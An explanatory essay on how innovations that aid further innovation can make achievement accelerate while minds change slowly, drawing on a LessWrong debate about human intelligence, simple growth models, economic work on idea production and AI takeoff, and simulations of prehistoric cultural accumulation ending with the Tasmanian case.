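# How innovations that improve the ability to innovate can cause sudden acceleration

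## The puzzle: gradual change in minds, sudden change in what they achieve

An innovation is a new technique, tool, idea or institution that others can adopt and keep. Many innovations do only one job, like a better fish hook that catches more fish. Others also make later innovations easier. Writing lets people learn of a discovery without meeting the discoverer, and machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools. These innovations raise innovative ability, which is the rate at which a person, population or system produces useful innovations, given everything it already has and knows. Higher innovative ability yields more innovations, some of which raise it again, creating an innovation feedback loop. If the loop is strong enough, what a species, an economy or a research field can do may accelerate suddenly while the minds behind it improve only gradually, or not at all.

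The usual example is humans. Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor several million years ago, and their brains follow the same general plan. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Humans once did much the same, then developed farming, cities and spacecraft in a small fraction of the time since the two lineages split. The difference in achievement looks far too large for the difference in brains.

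Asking which abilities chimpanzees lack helps narrow the puzzle. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, sorts skills into general cognitive (memory, abstraction), social (recognising faces, reading emotions) and cultural (language, imitation, teaching). On this account, chimpanzees do fairly well at the general and social skills and badly at the cultural ones. No other animal seems to have even a primitive language. Throat shape cannot be the whole reason, since parrots form words easily and have no such language either.

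### Barnett's two explanations

Matthew Barnett's LessWrong post *Might humans not be the most intelligent animals?* (23 December 2019) takes this line of thought further by separating two things that people usually lump together as intelligence. Raw innovative ability is the part of innovative ability that comes from the mind or machine itself, without inherited knowledge. Cultural learning is acquiring skills and knowledge from others instead of working them out alone. For example, a forager who could never have discovered how to make a poisonous root edible can learn how in an afternoon by watching an aunt.

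He suggested that humans may dominate the planet because they are good at cultural learning, and that some other animal may be better at working things out from scratch. He credited the economist Robin Hanson with the view that accumulated culture is what sets humans apart. As evidence, he pointed to children who grew up outside human society and seem strikingly incapable, and to the cases in Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* where inherited know-how worked better than individual cleverness. He also noted that humans have neither the most neurons of any animal nor the most in the forebrain.

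Readers pointed out that the evidence was thin. One looked through the neuron lists and became more convinced that humans are individually the cleverest animals. Only the African elephant has more neurons in total, about 50% more than humans. In the list of forebrain neurons, humans rank third and gorillas tenth, and the rest of the top ten are whales. Humans and gorillas are the only animals in the top ten of both lists, and every animal ranked above humans has a much heavier body. Another reader checked a paper that Barnett had cited as evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. In that paper, practised chimpanzees beat humans who hadn't practised, but humans who had practised beat them easily. Barnett amended the post to say he was no longer sure of the claim.

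He had claimed only that human superiority was not obvious, and he wanted animals to take a battery of cognitive tests. He recognized that such a battery would be hard to build, because most intelligence tests depend on language and human testers may choose tasks that humans happen to be good at. A high score also may not mean much, since computers already outdo people at some of the memory tasks in these tests without inventing anything.

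The question interested Barnett because of takeoff, which in AI forecasting means the period in which AI capabilities move from roughly human level to far beyond it. If raw innovative ability explains the human rise, then evolution crossed quite sharply from brains that could not innovate to brains that could, perhaps through one small change in architecture. AI developers might stumble on an equivalent change and see the same leap. If cultural learning explains the rise instead, AI progress should be smoother. The only abrupt step Barnett could find in cultural learning was from none to a little, and AI had already taken that step, since GPT-2, the text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned from human writing, if not very efficiently. He saw no hard boundary between learning from culture badly and learning from it well.

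This last step is weaker than it looks. As one commenter objected, any ability can be placed on a continuous scale, and a system already above zero may still improve a lot in one step. A new algorithm might take machines from picking up surface patterns in text to building deep concepts from it. The next improvement could therefore be large even though GPT-2 had already learned something from culture.

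### How slow change can produce a fast rise

A more basic reply in the same thread challenged the choice between the two explanations, starting with a confusion about speed. Barnett held that power built up through culture over tens of thousands of years would be harder to overturn than power that came from a simple difference in brains. A commenter pointed out that brains took even longer to evolve. Culture and biological evolution both pass on adaptations quickly, the latter at each birth, but culture acquires new ones rather slowly and biological evolution extremely slowly. Culture seems slower only if one compares how fast it acquires adaptations with how fast biology transmits them.

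The commenter then set out how raw innovative ability could have mattered a great deal without ever jumping. With the steps separated, the account runs like this:

1. A species is good enough at cultural learning for an innovation to survive for many generations. Its members innovate so rarely, though, that the innovations needed to start a feedback loop never turn up.
2. Natural selection slowly raises raw innovative ability.
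3. Innovations arrive a little more often. Because cultural learning preserves them, they pile up.
4. Some of them help their owners to innovate. At first this help is minor, and the rate of innovation still depends mostly on brains.
5. Eventually the pile is large enough for existing innovations to govern the rate of new ones. From here the rate can climb steeply with no further biological change.

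If this is possible, a sudden rise in what a species achieves is poor evidence for a sudden change in its brains. Barnett's argument relied on that inference, because the speed of the human rise made a small architectural change with large effects look likely on the first explanation. The commenter added that the inference is just as much of a problem for the second explanation, since human cultural learning also went from giving a modest advantage to giving dominance in a very short stretch of evolutionary time. If sudden results require a sudden cause, cultural learning must have jumped too, and nobody had a good candidate for that jump. Otherwise, raw innovative ability need not have jumped.

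In this account, raw innovative ability supplies the first innovations and cultural learning preserves innovations, so neither ability explains the rise alone. Developmental psychologists similarly call innovation and imitation the "dual engines" of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Cognition and Culture, a site on research into culture and the mind, describes the process as a ratchet, in which a technique spreads through a group by copying and people then improve on it. It also reports that the two abilities are unequal in young children, who copy techniques faithfully but have trouble devising solutions by themselves. This is what one would expect in a species that relies mostly on knowledge passed down from earlier generations, but most of these studies test individuals, and the feedback loop operates in populations.

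Copying alone would not be enough, however faithful. In a paper quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *On innovation*, Stefano Ghirlanda, who builds mathematical models of culture, and his colleagues argue that transmission cannot make the amount of culture grow exponentially unless culture also increases creativity. Without the fourth step, in which old innovations help produce new ones, a species with excellent memory and teaching would still accumulate knowledge, but at a pace set by its brains.

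Evidence from other animals gives some support to the first step. Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, reject the once conventional view that cumulative culture is uniquely human. How far other species qualify depends on how one defines cumulative culture. But if some animals do preserve and improve on techniques without building civilisations, then cumulative culture alone does not set off an acceleration, and a species can stay at the slow stage indefinitely.

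The comment was an argument about what is possible. It had no dates, no equations and no estimate of how much any real innovation helped with the next. It was also vague about the main quantity, which is how much innovations must help with later ones to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding anything new. On its own, the comment removes a reason to believe that human brains changed abruptly, but it doesn't establish whether they did.

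### Can raw ability be separated from culture?

The whole discussion assumes that raw innovative ability is a definite thing, which the same commenter doubted. The phrase could mean how well someone innovates on a task without help, using skills learned earlier from other people, or how well they would innovate if they had never learned from a culture at all. Barnett mostly meant the second, which is badly specified unless it says what upbringing the person gets instead. A human who grows up among bears is in an environment that suits bears, so comparing the two there is unfair to the human, and comparing them in a human household is unfair to the bear. Another participant made much the same complaint about the feral children, saying that they should be compared with animals that also had no parents to learn from and nowhere to explore, and that even then the conditions would be so strange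 that the results might mean little.

It also matters whose ability is being measured. Ramsey and Meneganzin, philosophers of science who write on how to characterise innovativeness, point out that studying it at several levels creates complications. Biologists rank whole groups of animals by how innovative they are, with crows and cockatoos near the top among birds. They have also linked innovativeness to brain size, to success in colonising new places and, in humans, to cultural complexity. A population could rank highly because its members are clever or because many of them are in contact with one another.

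Experiments can at least vary inherited knowledge while brains stay the same. Neuroscience News describes one in which more than 1,200 people played a computer game about creating innovations by combining items. One group combined familiar things such as rocks and branches, while another did the same task with arbitrary symbols, where knowledge of rocks and branches couldn't help. Players who could use their knowledge were much better at finding combinations that worked. But the symbol group had also grown up with language and probably with other games, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of only one kind of knowledge.

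The objection is a serious problem for the question in the title of Barnett's post, because there may be no fact about whether a human without culture is cleverer than a whale without culture. It is less of a problem for the feedback loop, which can be described without measuring raw innovative ability in isolation. The loop requires that innovations persist and that some of them raise the rate of later ones among people whose biology is roughly constant. Both conditions concern populations with their culture included.

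### Jumps and steep curves

So far, "sudden" has been used in two different senses, which a number series can help separate. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy imagines a civilisation whose inventors are robots and tracks it on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. Each step of 0.1 on the scale is a tenfold rise in energy. In his example, each step also gives the civilisation ten times as many robot inventors. The next step is harder, but it needs only twice as many inventors, so it takes a fifth of the time. The table compares his series with linear and exponential growth that start with the same first century.

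| Type of growth | First tenfold rise | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (the same amount added each year) | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Exponential (the same percentage added each year) | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| Faster than exponential (Clancy's robots) | 100 years | 20 years | 4 years | about 10 months |

However many steps are added to the bottom row, the total never exceeds 125 years. No real process can continue like this, because something must run out first. Clancy's imaginary civilisation goes from commanding a planet's energy to spanning the galaxy in under three months, although light needs tens of thousands of years to cross it. But the shape of the curve does not depend on his figures. If each step multiplies the robots by four instead of ten, each wait is half the previous one (100, 50, 25 years)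 and growth is still faster than exponential. This is true whenever each step adds more inventors than the next one requires.

Even this curve contains no jump. A true discontinuity skips levels, as when a quantity goes from 10 to 1,000 without ever being 100. The robot civilisation passes through every level, but faster and faster. People who predict a sudden AI takeoff mostly mean a steep curve like this one, though their critics sometimes think they mean that levels will be skipped. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, uses "discontinuity" in yet another way. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes her as saying that she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. In that sense, the spacing of the systems matters as much as the curve. An observer who saw the robots using ten times their original energy at year 100, and next saw them using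 a thousand times at year 124, would call that a jump.

Feedback alone also doesn't make growth fast on a human timescale. When Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, he expected the AI revolution to unfold over decades or longer, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, even though he thought inventions led to further inventions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view with the example of mechanical gears leading to the steam engine, which led to the railway. The commenter under Barnett's post also recognised a limit, which is that nobody can learn from a culture faster than the culture discovers things to teach. The commenter thought a culture of AI systems might make discoveries so quickly that its advances would look discontinuous to humans, but admitted that this sounded rather like a "soft" takeoff, the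 forecasters' term for a gradual one. The human rise also looks sudden or gradual depending on the timescale. It is almost a vertical line against millions of years of evolution, but for most of it a child could expect to grow up with nearly the same tools as its grandparents.

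## How the feedback loop turns gradual change into acceleration

The commenter who answered Barnett argued that minds could improve slowly while their achievements rose rapidly, but offered no equations. A very small model shows that this account can work if the feedback is strong enough. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its numbers, which are rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

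### A model with a threshold

Let *I* be the stock of innovations that a population has in use. Let *a* be its raw innovative ability, here the number of innovations its members would produce per unit of time if they had no earlier ones to build on. The stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a + 0.01I^2 - 0.2I$$

The squared term represents the feedback from innovations combining in pairs. Ten innovations make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The last term represents forgetting, which removes a fixed share of the stock per unit of time. The unit could be a decade or a thousand years.

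In a population with *a* = 0.9 that starts with no innovations, the stock grows, but so does forgetting. While the stock is small, forgetting removes more innovations than the pairs add. When the stock reaches 5, for example, pairs add 0.25 innovations per unit of time and forgetting removes 1. Gains and losses balance at a stock of about 6.8, and the stock stays there.

With *a* = 1.1 there is no such balance. The reason is easier to see after completing the square, which turns the equation into

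$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.01(I-10)^2 + (a-1)$$

A square cannot be negative, so the stock's rate of change is lowest at *I* = 10, where it equals *a* − 1. If *a* is below 1, the rate falls to zero before the stock reaches 10, and growth stops. Once *a* is even slightly above this threshold of 1, the rate is positive at every level, so the stock keeps growing. The table shows the stock over time for a population with *a* = 1.1 that starts at *I* = 0.

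| Time | Stock | Gained from raw ability | Gained from combining | Lost to forgetting | Net change per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.1 | 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 87 | 50 | 1.1 | 25 | 10 | 16.1 |
| 89 | 100 | 1.1 | 100 | 20 | 81.1 |

The stock takes 80 units of time to reach 20 and fewer than nine more to reach 100. By about time 90 the equation gives an infinite stock, which means the model is no longer realistic. Raw ability is 1.1 in every row, so all the fast growth happens while the minds stay the same.

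The same is true of a population whose stock has been steady at 6.8. Suppose, for simplicity, that *a* rises from 0.9 to 1.1 in one step and stays there. The stock takes about 25 units of time to reach 10 and another 40 to reach 20, then runs away within the next ten. An archaeologist who dated the explosion to those last ten units and looked for a change in brains at that date would find none, because the change came some 65 units earlier and the stock grew slowly at first. The delay can be much longer. A population that starts from zero runs away only at about time 304 if *a* is 1.01, but by time 24 if *a* is 2.

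A population can also cross the threshold through stronger feedback or less forgetting, without any change in raw ability. If the feedback coefficient is *b* instead of 0.01 and the forgetting rate is *c* instead of 0.2, the threshold for *a* is *c*²/(4*b*). Halving the forgetting rate therefore cuts the threshold to a quarter. A population stuck at *a* = 0.9 will take off if its forgetting rate falls from 0.2 to 0.18, which better teaching might achieve. The model shows that the human rise didn't require a sudden jump in either raw ability or cultural learning, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other as the cause.

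Borrowing enough techniques from a neighbour could also set off an acceleration, with no change in anyone's ability to innovate or remember. With *a* = 0.9, gains and losses balance at a second stock, about 13.2, but this balance is unstable. A stock slightly below it shrinks back to 6.8, and a stock slightly above it grows faster and faster. Chance might also push the stock past 13.2, because real innovations arrive irregularly. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) studies a random process in which items appear and disappear, and that process also has a long slow advance followed by an explosion in finite time. Once the stock is past 13.2, growth continues even if *a* falls back to 0.9.

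The model arguably treats raw ability too simply, because clever people presumably also make better use of existing innovations. If *a* also multiplies the squared term to reflect this, the threshold stays at exactly 1 with these numbers, but with *a* = 1.1 the runaway comes earlier, at about time 59.

### Weaker feedback, and a ceiling

The squared term matters much more than this detail. If 0.5√*I* replaces it, old innovations still help with new ones, but each addition helps less than the one before. When the stock is small, this feedback is stronger than the squared term. At a stock of 4, it adds 1 innovation per unit of time, compared with 0.16 from pairs.

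Yet a slow rise in raw ability produces only a slow rise in the stock, and there is no threshold at which the stock jumps. It settles near 13.8 when *a* = 0.9 and near 15.3 when *a* = 1.1, so a 22% increase in ability raises the stock by 11%. Even doubling *a* from 0.9 to 1.8 only takes the stock to about 20.

With linear feedback, where every innovation in use contributes the same amount, the outcome depends on whether feedback exceeds forgetting. Suppose each innovation helps produce 0.25 new ones per unit of time while forgetting removes 0.2. The stock eventually grows by 5% per unit of time and doubles about every 14 units, whatever *a* is. A population with *a* = 1.1 always has 22% more innovations than one with *a* = 0.9, but eventually grows at the same percentage rate. If each innovation contributes only 0.15, the stock settles at 18 for *a* = 0.9 and 22 for *a* = 1.1.

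Gradual change can still make a large difference here if it moves the feedback from just below the forgetting rate to just above it, because stagnation then gives way to exponential growth. But the growth rate rises from zero as the gap between them widens, so the transition is gradual.

The squared model still needs a ceiling. Suppose people can turn at most 20 combinations into usable innovations per unit of time, however many pairs are available. This limit takes effect only when the stock reaches about 45, so growth below that is unchanged. If a population starts with no innovations and *a* = 0.9, its stock still levels off at 6.8. With *a* = 1.1, the stock takes until time 80 to pass 20 but passes 100 at about time 99, then levels off at 105.5 instead of growing without limit.

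This version is the most useful for thinking about history because it has no infinities. The high plateau also exists for *a* = 0.9, at 104.5, but a population that starts from nothing never reaches it. A small difference in raw ability determines whether such a population reaches the high plateau, though it barely changes the plateau's height.

### The elasticity test

The squared term differs from the others in its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other things held fixed. Here, the elasticity measures how the innovation rate responds to the existing stock. The stock's growth rate is the innovation rate, or the amount added per unit of time, divided by the stock. If 1% more stock raises the amount added by more than 1%, the growth rate rises with no outside help, and if by less than 1%, it falls.

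This gives three regimes, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out as a general condition before applying it to AI. Below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock grows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that feedback keeps raising the growth rate even when outside inputs stay constant.

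The standard form of the test is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

$$\dot{A} = \nu L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

*A* is the stock of ideas, *Ȧ* the number of new ideas per year, *L* the number of researchers, and ν a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many of them find less than twice as much. The exponent φ is the elasticity of the innovation rate with respect to the stock of ideas. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) describes two effects on φ. Past discoveries make researchers more effective, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, and this raises φ. People also tend to find the easy ideas first, which lowers it. If φ is positive, the first effect is stronger.

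A positive φ creates a feedback loop, but growth doesn't necessarily accelerate. The table shows how long each doubling of the stock takes if the number of researchers stays constant and every case starts at a growth rate of 1% a year.

| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old ideas neither help nor hinder) | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | Falls |
| 0.5 | 83 years | 117 years | 166 years | Falls more slowly |
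| 1 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | Constant |
| 1.5 | 59 years | 41 years | 29 years | Rises |

With φ = 0.5, researchers are twice as productive once the stock has quadrupled. They would need to be four times as productive to maintain the same percentage growth, so percentage growth slows despite the feedback. With φ = 1.5, all later doublings, no matter how many, happen within 200 years of the start.

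Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also illustrates that feeding output back into a system accelerates growth only if output grows faster than inputs. In its example, a system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes twice as much reinvestment. If output has also doubled, growth stays at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, growth rises to 2%, and after another such doubling of inputs it reaches 4%.

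A machine able to design better machines may not cause an intelligence explosion if each better machine is sufficiently harder to design than the last. People have often overlooked this. Cunningham and colleagues quote the mathematician I. J. Good as an example, who wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring about an explosion.

Steady exponential growth is not evidence that φ equals 1 either. Several influential growth models of the early 1990s, including Paul Romer's, assumed φ = 1, which implied that adding researchers should permanently raise the growth rate. Jones objected that rich countries had added a great many researchers without growing faster. With φ below 1, growth can still be steady as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises by *n* per cent a year, ideas grow by λ*n*/(1 − φ) per cent. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and researchers increasing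 by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year indefinitely. Such an economy has feedback, but its growth fades if the number of researchers stops rising.

Exponential growth through feedback alone would require φ to be exactly 1, and Jones sees little intuitive or empirical support for that value. Growth would die out if φ were slightly lower and explode if it were slightly higher. He considers population a better candidate for a process that grows in proportion to its size, because twice as many people have roughly twice as many children.

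Several weak loops can also add up to a strong one. Cunningham and colleagues show that the total strength is the sum of the strengths of the loops, where each loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. Suppose 1% more innovations lets a region support 0.5% more people, and 1% more people produce 0.8% more innovations. That loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If existing innovations also help produce new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone. An estimate that leaves out one loop may therefore put a system in the wrong regime.

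The elasticity can also change over time, as it does in the threshold model. There the growth rate of the stock is *a*/*I* + 0.01*I* − 0.2. As the stock grows, raw ability contributes less to this rate and pairs contribute more. The rate starts to rise when pairs produce more innovations than raw ability does, which happens at a stock of about 10.5 with *a* = 1.1. This is the last stage of the commenter's account, in which existing innovations come to determine the rate of new ones. With *a* = 0.9 it would happen at about 9.5, but the stock stops growing at 6.8.

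So growth may accelerate later even if the elasticity is low today, and it may stop accelerating even if the elasticity is high. Forethought expects any accelerating system to meet steeper diminishing returns as it nears its limits, which makes the acceleration one part of an S-shaped curve. Jones admits that his smooth formula is convenient but that economists have little reason to believe it. Some ideas may unlock a series of others, and some fields may get stuck for a long time, as in his example of the journey time from New York to San Francisco.

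### Recombination as a source of strong feedback

The most developed argument for expecting an elasticity above 1 is that new ideas are combinations of old ones. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones that they can cross again. Each new idea can be combined with those already in the stock, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the stock itself.

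*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are good, the first round of research yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. Repeating the same calculation takes the total from 210 to about 319, 606, 1,931 and then more than 18,000. Growth slows from 49% in the first round to 41% in the second, which might suggest that ideas are running out, but it reaches about 870% in the sixth.

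Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used this mechanism to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, tinkerers have a small constant chance of turning any existing good into a new one, and smaller chances of succeeding when they combine two, three or four goods, as when someone put an engine on a glider. Combinations of four soon produce most of the new goods because there are so many of them. With the weights used in the paper, doubling the number of goods from 50 to 100 multiplies the rate at which new ones appear by almost sixteen, an elasticity of nearly 4. The model produces a very long period of near-stagnation and then a takeoff, without a special cause such as Calvinism or English political institutions.

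In Koppl and colleagues' model, takeoff is inevitable however rarely tinkerers succeed, because the model counts only the net increase in goods and so the stock can never get stuck. This is a much stronger claim than the threshold model supports. In the threshold model, a population can forget innovations as fast as it makes them and stay at 6.8 forever.

Their fit to world output from AD 1 to 2015 is not strong evidence either. They used historical population figures as an input instead of deriving them from the model, and they started with only 50 or 88 kinds of goods, though even a single Roman market town must have had more. Curves of this shape are also easy to produce. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) produces them by using recombination to explain biological, social and economic change alike, so matching one historical curve does little to show that recombination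 caused it.

A more basic doubt is whether the combinations are worth having. Twenty steps can be ordered in so many ways that someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. The economist George Akerlof is said to have responded to a similar calculation by asking how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream, meaning possible but not worth making.

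Jones formalized this doubt in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). Suppose each step up in quality makes a recipe ten times rarer. Ten ingredients, each of which a cook can use or leave out, allow about a thousand recipes, and the best is probably about three steps up. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes, with the best about six steps up, and thirty allow about a billion, with the best about nine steps up. The number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but the quality of the best one grows only in proportion to it. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially over time, so does quality, and there is no acceleration.

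This depends on excellent recipes being extremely rare. If they are more common, the best one can improve explosively as well, so we can't predict how fast it will improve just by counting the possible combinations. Teng, an economist at Yale, also asks whether recombination limits the supply of new ingredients by crowding out fundamentally new ideas, since people who rearrange known components aren't looking for unknown ones.

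Weitzman himself thought that growth is limited by how many potential ideas people can turn into usable form, because potential ideas soon become so plentiful that their number stops mattering. Someone has to build the prototype, plant the hybrid and wait for the harvest, or test the compound. In the threshold model, this limit is the ceiling of 20 combinations. Once that ceiling is reached, the elasticity depends on how the ceiling changes.

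If the ceiling never moves, growth stops at a plateau. If it rises in proportion to the stock, say to 0.3 combinations for every innovation in use, the acceleration ends at a stock of 30 and growth settles at about 10% per unit of time. The acceleration continues only if the ceiling rises faster than the stock. When a population already has more combinations than it can try, a quicker way of trying them helps far more than one more ingredient.

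## Human prehistory: models of culture and the archaeological record

Stone tools are the longest record of human invention. The oldest known ones come from Lomekwi in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) made much the same tools for long stretches, separated by comparatively short bursts in which many new techniques appeared. Researchers have usually looked for an outside cause of each burst, such as a change in the climate or the brain. Three biologists then at Stanford built simulations to test whether innovation alone could produce the bursts.

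### Leaps, toolkits and combinations

Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, simulated a population of fixed size that accumulates "tools", their word for any innovation. New tools arise in three ways:

1. A lucky leap is an idea that owes nothing to existing tools, such as the first fishing net. Everyone has the same small chance of one at each time step, which may stand for a generation or any other period.
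2. Each leap opens up a toolkit of between 1 and 20 further tools. Once people have nets, a weight to sink them becomes worth inventing, and so does a similar net for catching animals on land.
3. People can combine the new tool with existing ones. Only some combinations are useful, and the population drops the rest immediately.

In the basic runs, 100 people each have a 0.002 chance of a leap per time step, so a leap occurs about once every five steps. The chance of a toolkit invention is usually at least ten times higher.

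With leaps alone, the number of tools grows one at a time and, on average, linearly. With toolkits, little happens until a leap arrives, and then about ten tools follow in quick succession. Average growth is still linear, because a late leap brings no more tools than an early one. With combinations, the bursts get bigger over time, because a leap that arrives when the population has 500 tools has far more possible partners than one that arrives when it has 50. The total grows roughly with the square of time if leaps combine only with other leaps, and exponentially if they can also combine with earlier combinations.

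In all of these versions, leaps arrive at a constant rate however much the population knows, so the innovation feedback loop is incomplete. In an extension, Kolodny and colleagues let some combinations count as leaps, which then produce toolkits and combinations of their own. The stock then sometimes grows faster than exponentially. In some cases the bursts also merge into a smooth curve as the stock grows, so strong feedback need not produce a jagged record.

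The assumption that small inventions greatly outnumber leaps has some support from a study of modern programmers. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 14 years of competitions in which entrants could copy and alter each other's code. They counted 16 successful tweaks of the current best entry for every successful leap, and the leaps varied much more in how well they performed. But contestants could see at once from their score whether a change had worked, which few prehistoric toolmakers could do.

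### How a population loses what it knows

At every step of the simulation, each tool also has a small chance of disappearing, which is lower if more people know it. When a leap disappears, its toolkit and combinations disappear too. People who forget the sinker soon reinvent it if they still have nets, but people who forget nets must wait for another leap. Most losses are therefore small and brief, but occasionally there is a collapse that takes a long time to repair. Eventually losses balance inventions, and the number of tools levels off at what Kolodny and colleagues call the cultural carrying capacity.

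A change in the environment can also make tools useless. When such changes happen about once in 10,000 generations, the population accumulates many specialised tools and loses most of them at the next change. When they happen about once in 100 generations, people mainly accumulate tools that work in both environments, so each change does less harm.

How people share knowledge matters as much as how many people there are. If ten people in a population of 100 know everything and the other ninety know only half, their stock of knowledge settles at about the size it would reach among fewer than 75 people who all knew everything. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* similarly argues that specialist guilds can raise the number of techniques in a society but leave fewer people to preserve each one.

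### Innovations that change the plateau

In a second paper, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, let a few leaps alter the conditions of the simulation itself. Under their simplifying assumptions, the number of leaps that a population can sustain is

$$n = N^2\,\frac{P_{\text{lucky}}}{P_{\text{loss}}}$$

where *N* is the number of people, *P*<sub>lucky</sub> each person's chance of a leap, and *P*<sub>loss</sub> the rate of forgetting. Population enters as a square because twice as many people make twice as many leaps and also keep each one twice as long. Toolkits follow the same rule. Combinations grow with the fourth power of population, so 40% more people can sustain about twice as many leaps and nearly four times as many combinations.

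One kind of game-changing innovation produces more food, and in the simulation it multiplies the population by a random number between 1.2 and 1.6. The other kind, such as writing or a technique for reciting oral tradition accurately, improves memory and multiplies the rate of forgetting by a number between 0.5 and 0.9. Kolodny and colleagues chose these ranges to make the graphs easy to read, and report that other ranges do not change the pattern. Either kind of innovation raises the level at which the stock plateaus, and the stock then climbs quickly towards that level.

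In the runs with food innovations, the population starts at 80 and a game-changer appears on average about once every 6,250 steps. In one of two runs with identical settings, the game-changers happened to arrive far apart, and the stock rose in jumps with long plateaus between them. In the other, they arrived closer together, and the stock climbed without levelling off. An archaeologist would probably call the first a series of revolutions and the second gradual progress, though the process and the minds were the same in both.

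Game-changers can also be lost. Kolodny and colleagues think a community is unlikely to lose a way of getting food, because many people know it and they would soon go hungry without it. Writing is easier to lose because only a small group may know how to write, and the damage from losing it is spread over generations, so people may not notice in time to reinvent it.

The simulations show that a burst of culture does not require a change in brains, since *P*<sub>lucky</sub> never rises. Kolodny and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether any particular real burst happened this way. They also leave acceleration largely unexplained. They assume that a leap is less likely to raise the food supply if the population is already large, because large populations already use more of the land's resources. This exactly cancels the extra leaps that more people produce, so food innovations arrive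 at a constant average rate. Over many such innovations the population grows exponentially, but its growth rate does not rise as it would in self-sustaining acceleration.

Archaeological epochs got shorter over time. The Lower Palaeolithic lasted about 3 million years, the Middle about 255,000 and the Upper about 40,000. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that game-changing innovations might become more frequent as culture accumulates, which would explain the shortening, but they only speculate about this and don't simulate it. The epochs are also weak evidence of acceleration, because archaeologists chose the boundaries and know the recent past in more detail.

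Another extension, *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, simulates several populations that innovate separately and exchange migrants. In this model, more contact between populations can set off a large burst of innovation even if no one becomes better at inventing.

### Inventing, copying and numbers of people

In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008), Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues started from historical counts of such things as scientific discoveries and musical works, which often grow exponentially. They argued that copying cannot produce this growth unless culture also makes people more inventive.

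One much-cited series lists outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that a rising number of contributions does not show rising complexity. The number of people who could contribute was also growing, so the increase may partly reflect more inventors rather than better-equipped ones.

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland compared the effects of entirely new inventions, modifications of existing traits, combinations of traits, and copying accuracy. Small improvements in copying accuracy were enough to start accumulation. Combination and modification mattered less, and entirely new inventions hardly mattered at all. This finding is compatible with the previous result, though the two seem opposed. Accurate copying determines whether traits last long enough to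 build on, and the effect of culture on invention determines how fast they then accumulate. Copying accuracy is also not fixed by biology, since people can invent better ways of teaching.

The best-known model of the effect of numbers is Joseph Henrich's, from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners may surpass their teacher by luck or insight. The average skill level then changes per generation by

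$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

With more learners, it is more likely that someone does exceptionally well and becomes the next generation's teacher. The skill improves only with more than about 616 learners if α is seven times β, and more than about 1,674 if α is eight times β. A shrinking population therefore loses its hardest skills first and may keep improving at easy ones. Each additional person also helps less than the last, because improvement depends on the logarithm of population, so every doubling adds the same 0.69β to each generation's improvement.

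### The Tasmanian case

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had a few thousand people and one of the simplest toolkits on record. Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate fish with scales, though their ancestors had done both. They also lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few people learning from one another to maintain the hardest skills.

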